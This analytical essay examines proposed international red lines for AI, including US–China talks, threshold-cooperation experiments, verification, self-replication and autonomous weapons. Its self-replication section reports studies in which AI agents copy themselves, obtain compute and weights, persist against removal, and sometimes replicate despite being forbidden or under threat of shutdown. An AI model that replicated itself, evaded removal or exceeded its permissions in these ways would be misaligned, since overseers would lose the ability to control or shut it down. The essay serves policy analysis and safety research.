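| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | Ten examples, none endorsed | People from both, no governments |
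| Leaders' Call, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Refers to thresholds but sets none | Neither at launch |
| Statement on self-improvement, September 2026 | 22 organisations and nine individuals | Asks governments to set one | No governments |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Neither government |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

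The United States and China have been negotiating with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement set a clear limit but included no inspections or penalties.

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They still agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The first meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

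On 29 September Trump published a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Google and Meta were willing to make these commitments to their own government but not to join the Paris Call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. The two presidents also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans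 in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

These talks involve the two governments whose agreement matters most. The multilateral texts are more detailed but include neither government. A guardrail that neither side has publicly defined cannot yet serve as a red line, because neither could show that the other had crossed it.

### Whether a threshold makes rivals cooperate

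Supporters of red lines expect rivals to cooperate because they share a fear of disaster. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that even hostile governments have a common interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with a game in which players tried to avert a catastrophe.

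Students played in groups of ten. Each could pay up to 20 chips into a common fund. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund earned each player €0.05, which represented the ordinary benefits of cutting emissions. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player suffered a large loss. Before paying, players proposed a target for the group and said how much they would give, but they could break these pledges.

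Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game:

| Threshold for the group | Loss per player if the group falls short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | Groups usually avoided the loss |
| 150 chips | Between €10 and €20 | Groups usually avoided the loss |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | Cooperation collapsed |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | Between €10 and €20 | Cooperation collapsed |

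Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous. The players' incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players each give 15. Even a selfish tenth player would give the last 15 chips, because they cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15. If the others give very little, contributing is a waste. The players are therefore in a coordination game, where each wants to match the others, and pledges help them do so.

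If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip the group gives after the first 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit, while the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all be better off if everyone contributed. But each player does better by not contributing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Players still set collective targets, but gave far less than the targets required.

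In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible tipping points around 150 to see how much certainty groups need to cooperate. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp change in behaviour at a dividing line between the two.

The payoffs show roughly where the dividing line falls. Suppose the group has paid enough to reach the top of the range, so that it is safe, and let w be the width of the range in chips. A player who takes back one €1 chip saves €0.95 after losing the ordinary benefit, and adds 1/w to the chance of losing €15. Leaving the chip in the fund is the better choice if:

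15/w > 0.95, which means w < 15.8

Players therefore still have a reason to cooperate when the threshold is uncertain by about eight chips either side of 150. Halving the original range, from 100 chips to 50, would not remove the incentive to defect. Better science helps cooperation only if it reduces the uncertainty far enough.

Nobody can locate a point of no return for AI that precisely, so the experiments give reason to doubt that fear of it will be enough. But AI differs from the game in ways that matter to the result.

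If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, by the same arithmetic they would have a reason to cooperate as long as the range of possible thresholds was no wider than about 158 chips, so a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 would not remove that reason. A government that believes uncontrolled AI could destroy it is in that position, but one that thinks this very unlikely must multiply the loss by a small probability, which brings it back towards the original game.

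The temptation is also larger. A player who refuses to pay saves at most €11, whereas a country that crosses a red line while its rivals hold back might expect a lasting economic or military lead.

The game also adds up everyone's contributions, much as emissions add up in the atmosphere, so one player can make up for another. With AI, however, a single developer might be enough to release a self-replicating system. A government that fears such a release has a strong reason to comply if everyone else is complying, since its own breach could cause the disaster, but its restraint achieves much less if it expects even one rival to cheat. Mutual confidence therefore matters more for AI than it did for the students in the game.

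### A certain line around an uncertain danger

One reply to the experiments, similar to Jaeger and Jaeger's defence of 2°C as a focal point, is that people can agree on an exact line without knowing where the danger begins. A treaty could, for example, require an inspection before any training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Governments could tell whether a developer had exceeded that figure even if they did not know which model will be the first to escape control.

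The reply is only half right, because the students could also agree on an exact target. When the real threshold was uncertain, they didn't keep to the target, since nothing in particular happened to a group that missed it by a few chips. A threshold of exactly 150 worked because any group that fell short automatically suffered the loss. An agreed line carries no automatic consequence, so the parties have to impose one themselves.

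Suppose a country would gain g by crossing the line. The others detect the breach and respond with probability p, and their response costs the country L. Crossing does not pay if:

p × L > g

To deter a breach that others have a 50% chance of detecting and responding to, the response must make the offender lose more than twice what it gains. The loss of market access that the Beijing scientists proposed is a penalty of this kind. So is the end of the other side's restraint, which would badly hurt a country that feared an unrestricted race. The meeting of states envisaged in the leaders' Call would do an offender very little harm unless the states decided on further action.

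The 2°C limit carried no penalty, and emissions kept growing for years. Even a precise red line can be set beyond the point where the danger begins, in which case all the parties may comply and still suffer the disaster.

### What verification would have to show

The probability p depends on verification, and different red lines need different kinds. To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners have used them for. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) asks governments to invest in technology that verifies this through the hardware, so that a later agreement can include both China and the United States. Such technology would have to satisfy two governments that do not trust each other, without exposing commercial or military secrets to either.

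To check compliance with a capability line, inspectors would have to test the models that companies use internally, because a system that can replicate or improve itself is dangerous before its release. The signatories of the AI Safety Connect statement want auditors, not companies, to decide what to test, and to be free to publish what they find. A passed test would prove little if the model could be concealing its abilities, so the auditors would also need some assurance that it was not. The fifth Beijing line is meant to provide that assurance.

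Tests also bring back some of the uncertainty that an exact line was meant to remove. If a treaty sets the line at 50 per cent, and one laboratory finds that a model can copy itself in 40 per cent of attempts while another finds 60 per cent, both sides can claim to be right. Compute is easier to measure but tracks the danger less closely. A treaty could therefore use compute as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues propose, to decide which developers to inspect, and then use a capability test to decide what those developers may do next.

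Inspectors could also check whether a developer has followed agreed steps, such as reporting a training run or pausing for an outside test. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Checking agreed steps is more promising than trying to certify that a model is harmless, because a missed step leaves a clearer record than a hidden ability. Inspectors would still need to know about every large training run, including secret ones.

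The autumn texts provide for little verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where participants want immediate results, but Canada's version of the same sentence omits the word. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing arrangements. None of the declarations gives American or Chinese inspectors access to laboratories in the other country.

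## The red line on self-replication

An AI system would cross this red line if it made a working copy of itself without human approval. The Beijing scientists and the organisers of the *Global Call* both suggest banning this. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI systems had already crossed it. But the researchers had told the systems to copy themselves and ran them on a machine that held everything they needed. Whether that counts as crossing the line depends on what the ban is meant to prevent.

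*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the program around the model that carries out its commands. If an agent copies only the program, the copy still depends on the developer's servers to run the model. Pan and colleagues point out that shutting down those servers then stops both the agent and its copy.

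### Why nobody might be able to recall the copies

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it quickly. It cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes, because other people already have them. A model that copied its own weights to outside machines would put its developer in the same position, except that possibly nobody would know where the copies were. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, observe that people would have to disable every copy to contain such a model.

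Disabling every copy quickly gets harder as the number of copies grows. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and removing any given copy, and the chances are independent, they have a 37 per cent chance of removing all of 100 copies (0.99<sup>100</sup>) and less than a 1 per cent chance of removing all of 500. In practice the chances would not be independent. A weakness shared by all the copies might let defenders remove them together, and a single country that refused to help might shelter many of them.

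Defenders may not need to catch every copy at once. If each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before someone removes it, the population dies out, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. If the average is above one, the population grows even after the developer has shut down the original. An average of one is therefore a tipping point, like the Greenland ice sheet's. The point of no return comes later, when the copies have spread so widely that no available effort could bring the average back below one.

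The need for hardware helps defenders. In one experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, each agent with its own weights had four data-centre graphics processors, and owners of such equipment have good reason to watch for unauthorised use. But Pan and colleagues also got compressed versions of their models to replicate between two machines with mid-range processors. As models become more efficient and hardware cheaper, more machines could host a copy.

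### The stages of replication

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into four stages. People have fewer ways to respond at each one:

| Stage | What the AI system has achieved | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing resources | It can use machines outside its developer's control | Close the account or disconnect the machines |
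| Obtaining the weights | Its weights are outside the developer's security | Delete them, if they know where every copy is |
| Running a copy | A second system works without the first | Find it and shut it down |
| Persisting | Copies keep running or reappear when people try to remove them | Possibly nothing that works reliably |

Persistence is the stage that makes the outcome hard to reverse. A running copy in a known location is a security failure, but its host can switch it off. The loss of the weights matters because the developer can no longer stop every copy by turning off its own servers.

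An open-weight model does not have to steal its weights, because its developer has already published them for anyone to download. Protection therefore depends on the other three stages.

### Whether AI systems have crossed the line

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested one system built on Meta's Llama model and another built on Alibaba's Qwen model. They told each system to make a running copy of itself on the same device. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine. Neither ever refused. Some attempts took more than 30 steps, and the systems often worked around errors without help, although one of them failed after mistakenly shutting down its own model.

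OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for stronger models, so the result was a useful correction. But the researchers had supplied the computing resources and the weights, so the system only had to complete the third stage, running a copy. They also described a system that replicated to avoid being shut down, but a person had arranged for it to receive an order to copy itself when someone tried to stop it. This test shows how a malicious user might exploit replication, but provides little evidence about whether an AI system would try to survive without such an order.

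The same group later tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) argues that earlier studies missed this ability because they tested separate subtasks and never the whole process.

RepliBench does test separate subtasks, and its results are more mixed. Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds in any of ten attempts, so one that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts has about an even chance of passing. The chance of failure also grows with each added stage. A system with a 50 per cent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only about 6 per cent of the time.

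The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reproduces results from the UK institute in which two models did well at obtaining computing resources and less evenly at the other tasks, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that those demonstrations fell far short of robust persistence.

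Three months later, Air and colleagues reported that AI agents had broken into deliberately vulnerable test machines and installed working copies of AI models on them, and that some of those copies then did the same to other machines.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does not include that experiment. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers AI systems only up to the middle of 2025. Two of the 19 studies it rates for quality, the Fudan group's second paper and RepliBench, concern replication. It counts the Fudan paper as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Under the review's rules, an even split makes the ability "speculative", which means that the evidence conflicts, not that replication is unlikely.

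The two studies conflict less than their shared label, "self-replication", suggests. The Fudan group showed that a system could run a copy of itself once it had the resources and the weights. RepliBench also tested whether a system could obtain the resources and weights and keep the copy running, so a model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail RepliBench.

### What counts as crossing it

The answer therefore depends on which of three meanings governments give to the line:

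| Meaning of the line | Have AI systems crossed it? |
|---|---|
| Copying in a prepared test | Yes, by December 2024 |
| Copying under realistic obstacles | Partly, against weak defences in a laboratory |
| Surviving attempts at removal | Nobody has shown this outside simple tests |

The Beijing red line bans AI systems from being able to copy themselves without approval, not only from doing so. The Fudan systems had approval, so they did not break the ban by copying themselves. But a system that can copy itself when told to can probably also do so without being told, so they arguably had the forbidden ability.

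The best evidence on removal comes from Liu and colleagues, who told AI agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. Of 21 model set-ups, 18 made copies of themselves in at least one trial. Most kept adding copies to the group that the process was cutting back, which achieved nothing. Only seven set-ups moved to a separate group that the process did not touch, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 per cent of trials. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. They also faced a simple program, whereas people trying to remove an escaped system would change their methods when the first one failed.

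Releasing a self-replicating system to see whether anyone could remove it would be the decisive test, but researchers cannot responsibly run it. Uuk and colleagues accept that strong real-world evidence may be impossible to obtain for the most dangerous abilities. If governments chose survival as their red line, the first conclusive proof of a breach might be an escape that nobody could reverse. This would repeat the mistake of waiting for tide gauges to record sea-level rise before acting on Greenland.

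### A threshold several levels earlier

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, by Deepika Raman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts self-replication as a possible red line. It argues that the threshold that triggers action must lie "several levels prior to this point", to leave a margin of safety. But it does not name those levels, and its own table of recommended thresholds still lists the ability to self-replicate, with no earlier step, so someone else has to work out where the earlier threshold should be.

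The principle makes sense because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and users can often get around its safeguards. Raman and colleagues also suggest judging a model by the upper end of the uncertainty in its test results. This makes a large difference in small tests. If a system fails to replicate in all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be too high, since a system with that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

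The following ladder is only an illustration of what the missing levels might look like. No government or company has adopted it.

| Level | What tests show | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system copies itself on a prepared machine when told to | The developer reports this and tests further |
| 2 | It makes copies against instructions, or more than its task needs | The developer restricts its permissions and caps the number of copies |
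| 3 | It gets past realistic safeguards to obtain either computing resources or its weights | The developer pauses wider use until outside evaluators have checked its security |
| 4 | It completes the first three stages of replication, unaided, in a sealed and realistic test | The developer stops using the system and stops work on stronger ones |
| 5 | Its copies survive a serious attempt to remove them from a sealed network | Governments prepare for an escape as an emergency |
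| Red line | It copies itself outside a test without approval | Defenders try to find every copy |

Level 3 seems the best place for the operative threshold. A system at that level has shown it can defeat a barrier people rely on, but it still has to put the stages together and survive a search. Waiting for level 4 would mean relying on defenders to remove copies, which nobody knows how to test well.

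The developer of an open-weight model has to apply the threshold before publishing the weights, because it cannot pause the model afterwards. The threshold should also be stricter, since such a model needs only computing resources to replicate. Raman and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for models that developers intend to publish, for example halfway to the level of a human expert.

One new model might climb several levels of the ladder at once, so the margin of time also depends on how fast AI is improving. Some models may already be at level 3. The Fudan systems reached level 1 in 2024, and whether the 2026 experiment reached level 3 depends on how realistic its weak defences were. Adopting the threshold now could therefore mean pausing some models immediately, much as a limit of 1°C would have required drastic cuts by the time of the Paris Agreement.

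The largest developers have moved in the other direction. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

### Whether early levels would catch ordinary cloud administration

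Copying software is a routine part of running an online service. When more people use a website, cloud software starts extra copies of the programs behind it and removes them when demand falls. An AI agent that manages such a service has to do the same.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on this kind of job. Each agent was part of an overloaded service and had to bring its load back to a healthy level. Nobody told it to copy itself, but doing so was a sensible solution. Systems using Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. A ban at level 1 would therefore prohibit competent administration, so the ladder requires only reporting and further tests at that level.

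The number of copies is more informative. The Qwen system made more copies than the task required in every trial, while the Claude system never did. Zhang and colleagues treat the extra copies as a sign of uncontrolled replication. They might equally reflect poor judgement about how much capacity the service needed, and the owner could still delete all the copies. The Claude copies did not contain the model's weights, because the model ran on outside servers.

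Disobedience is a better warning sign. In another version of the test, the researchers forbade the agents to use the service's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine, while one version of Qwen3-32B still did so in nine. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials. Zhang and colleagues consider this a concerning tendency, but one extra trial out of ten could easily be due to chance. The agents also had conflicting orders, since they still had to fix the overload.

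Owners could separate permitted from forbidden copying by giving permission in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes this because agents copy themselves too quickly for a person to approve each copy. The law would set minimum registration requirements, and each organisation would add its own rules on replication. Every new copy would need an entry in a register, and the system that passes on agents' actions would block those from unregistered copies. This would let cloud administration continue and make unapproved copies easier to spot, but it would not stop a copy that had escaped to a machine outside the scheme.

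The objection is more serious for a ban on the *ability* to replicate, such as the example in the *Global Call*. Any agent that can run a large online service has part of that ability, so a broad reading would cover many useful systems. A threshold at level 3 avoids most of this problem, because an administrator works with the owner's permission and does not need to get past the owner's safeguards.

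Security testing is the main exception. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, and an AI model that is good at this work may well reach level 3. An early threshold would restrict some of that work. Governments could still allow it under supervision, on isolated networks where the model can't access its weights. This would sacrifice less safety than moving the threshold closer to the red line for every system.

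## The red line on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without further human involvement. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for years, including to shoot down missiles approaching warships. Governments therefore cannot ban the whole class before anyone has it, and are trying to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. The *Global Call*, for example, suggests prohibiting weapons that kill without meaningful human control. On 21 November 2026, 128 countries agreed in Geneva to draft rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

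### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty since 2021. It gives its reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The treaty would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright:

- weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what they will do
- weapons designed or used to attack people

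Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. Armed forces could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. Where feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Otherwise it would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

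These limits follow from how the weapons work. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a target profile, such as the heat or radar signature of a type of tank. Its user does not choose the specific target and usually does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The user therefore has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. This is feasible for a warship, which remains a military target. It is harder for a bus carrying soldiers, which becomes a civilian object again after they get off. It is hardest for people, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection at once, and a sensor may not detect the change.

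The ICRC's main examples of unpredictable weapons are those that keep learning after launch and some swarms, whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon that its operator cannot understand or predict is like firing blind.

The ban on targeting people is clearer than the ban on unpredictable weapons. A target profile either represents people or it doesn't, although a software update could change that without changing anything an inspector could see. "Unpredictable" is vaguer because no weapon is perfectly predictable in battle. When the ICRC first made its proposal, one expert told Defense One (2021) to expect the debate to shift to what the word means.

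The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon covers devices as simple as a landmine, because the victim sets it off without any decision by the person who laid it. The definition excludes software that recommends targets for people to approve, however much AI the software uses.

### Why human control is a matter of degree

Governments have no agreed definition of meaningful human control. Roughly, it means that the people using a weapon understand what it will do, judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful, and can stop it. In a paper for the Geneva talks that the United Nations (2019) published, the ICRC listed three things a supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a radio link. A supervisor can have more or less of each, as these illustrative examples show:

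| What varies | More control | Less control |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Ten minutes for each attack | Ten seconds |
| Information | Live images and recent intelligence | An old record and a computer's score |
| Targets per operator | One | Hundreds |
| Area and duration | One square kilometre for an hour | A whole district for a day |
| Means of stopping an attack | A working link throughout | None after launch |

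The number of civilian vehicles a weapon is likely to encounter depends on the area it searches multiplied by how long it searches. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour, on average, enters each ten square kilometres of a war zone. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for one hour will encounter 0.1 vehicles on average, so its user can reasonably expect it to encounter none. A weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter about 20, and its user has to rely on the software to distinguish them from military trucks. Both users decided to launch, but the first had far more control over the result.

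Unlike temperature, human control can't be measured on a single scale, because it has several dimensions with no common unit. An operator with better images but less time than before may have gained or lost control, depending on the attack. People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias, so an operator who approves every strike may in practice be deciding very little.

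Governments could still measure some components of human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, lists limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks as ways of ensuring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that some governments prefer to "meaningful human control". The draft gives no figures for these limits. A maximum of, say, one hour or five attacks would be somewhat arbitrary, as 2°C was, but armed forces could tell whether they had exceeded it.

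### From the first mandate to the Geneva decision

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its members decided to hold the talks in 2013, began expert meetings in 2014, and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* follows the group's work. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

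In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC urged governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to "conclude such negotiations by 2026" (quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*). At the UN General Assembly, 152 countries then backed a resolution on the issue. But the expert group received the weaker task of drafting the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, expected governments to miss the deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

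The draft became weaker as the deadline approached. Under the December 2025 version, states were still to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting military objects. By July 2026 that restriction was gone, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out, and the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC asked governments to add both the restriction and the prohibition, so that the text would do more than repeat existing law. One of the December draft's main prohibitions, for example, covers autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which are already illegal.

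The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the delegates' discussion of the report the following week. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had insisted on fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise human control, but the American delegate singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a major advance.

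Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

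In talks that ended early on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument because some countries had refused to "negotiate" one, according to its Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Thoeni expects the next stage to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones governments can regulate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

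The decision still gives the drafters the task of writing an instrument, which the previous mandate did not clearly do. They also start from text that all members, including the United States, Russia and China, have accepted. But a government that opposes binding rules can use its veto again in two years.

Supporters of a treaty have two ways to get around the veto. Panama's delegate suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference to negotiate. Countries could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines. The delegates of South Africa and South Korea warned that separate talks would divide the effort and might leave out major military powers.

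### The case that existing law is enough

Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also requires attackers to take precautions and forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. These rules apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. Russia's delegate told the September session that there was no convincing reason to add preventive bans. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce violations of the law and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

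The American argument is more about the order of steps. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty negotiations would probably fail while governments disagreed so deeply. The United States and five allies wanted to clarify first how existing law restricts autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the US delegate listed unresolved questions, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and asked for several more years and more meetings.

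Both arguments have some merit. An autonomous weapon that recognises targets accurately might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier or an unguided shell. A ban written too early might cover the wrong systems, and India's delegate warned against stigmatising a technology that is still developing.

Even the ICRC thinks existing law already bans many unpredictable weapons, because it considers them indiscriminate by nature. It still supports a treaty because governments disagree about what the law requires, and each one reviews its own weapons. Two armed forces could examine the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and a treaty would give them a common answer.

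Existing law does less to prevent autonomous weapons from targeting people. It allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so a machine that could reliably recognise enemy soldiers and notice when they surrendered might comply. The ICRC doubts that this is realistic in combat. It also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine select people to kill, and better sensors would not answer that objection. A government that shares the ethical objection needs a new rule, but one that cares only about results can reasonably ask for evidence that the machines do worse than people.

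The American position has also affected a contract with the AI company Anthropic. In a dispute over the contract, the Pentagon refused additional restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. If existing law is the only limit, what these weapons may do depends on whose interpretation of the law prevails.

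### Maven and the Minab school

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the department's drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the Pentagon and the drafters in Geneva keep to their timetables, the command will have been operating for about a year when the drafters finish.

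AI already helps choose targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by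 26 November.

These accounts are partly compatible. If an old database still listed the building as a military site, the software could have processed the record correctly, and a person could still have relied on it too much and approved the strike too readily. Only the Pentagon's evidence could show whether this happened.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have been shorter or, with several people working at once, longer. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 167 hours of work, which seven posts staffed around the clock could cover in a day. Whether the operators had meaningful control depends on how many people checked the targets, what they could see and whether they felt free to refuse.

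The Red Cross treaty would not have applied to Maven, even if AI contributed to the mistake, because a person approved the targets. Existing law did apply, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. As AI produces targets faster, commanders can cut the time for each approval from minutes to seconds without removing the person, so a ban on full autonomy may come too late to protect human judgement. A guardrail would also have to limit this loss of review time, for example by setting a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of targets per operator.

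### A ban before use and a ban after it

In 1995 governments prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on the battlefield. In 1997 a group of countries banned anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for decades, killing or maiming large numbers of civilians.

The landmine ban came after weaker rules had failed. A 1980 protocol restricted the use of mines, but governments soon considered it inadequate. In 1996 they added rules that required fences and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. Within a year, most countries decided that this was not enough either and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The number of victims fell greatly afterwards. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and the ICRC notes that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries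 do.

The laser ban prevented the harm instead of reducing it, and all three of those powers are parties to it. The ICRC concludes that a ban works best if it comes before anyone has deployed the weapon. No army then has to destroy a stockpile or retrain its soldiers, and no manufacturer loses an existing business.

Two cases are not enough to show that timing made the difference. Blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon, and armies had many other ways to disable an enemy. They also kept the lasers they valued more, since the protocol permits lasers aimed at equipment. Governments may have accepted the ban early because they gave up little. Autonomous weapons could offer much larger advantages, including drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, so an early ban on them would have been harder to agree on even in 2013.

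Judging by both treaties, a partial ban seems easier to reach than a total one. The 1997 landmine treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off but permits those designed for vehicles. The ICRC's proposed wording for autonomous weapons closely follows that treaty's and covers any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Since the treaty already bans one simple autonomous weapon that targets people, the proposal would extend an existing red line to more capable machines.

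The two parts of the Red Cross proposal also differ in timing. It is much too late to prevent defensive systems that shoot down missiles, and few people want to, but there may still be time to prevent weapons that target people. ABC News cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but have not spread widely. A ban in the next few years would therefore fall between the laser and landmine cases.

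### What would be hard to reverse

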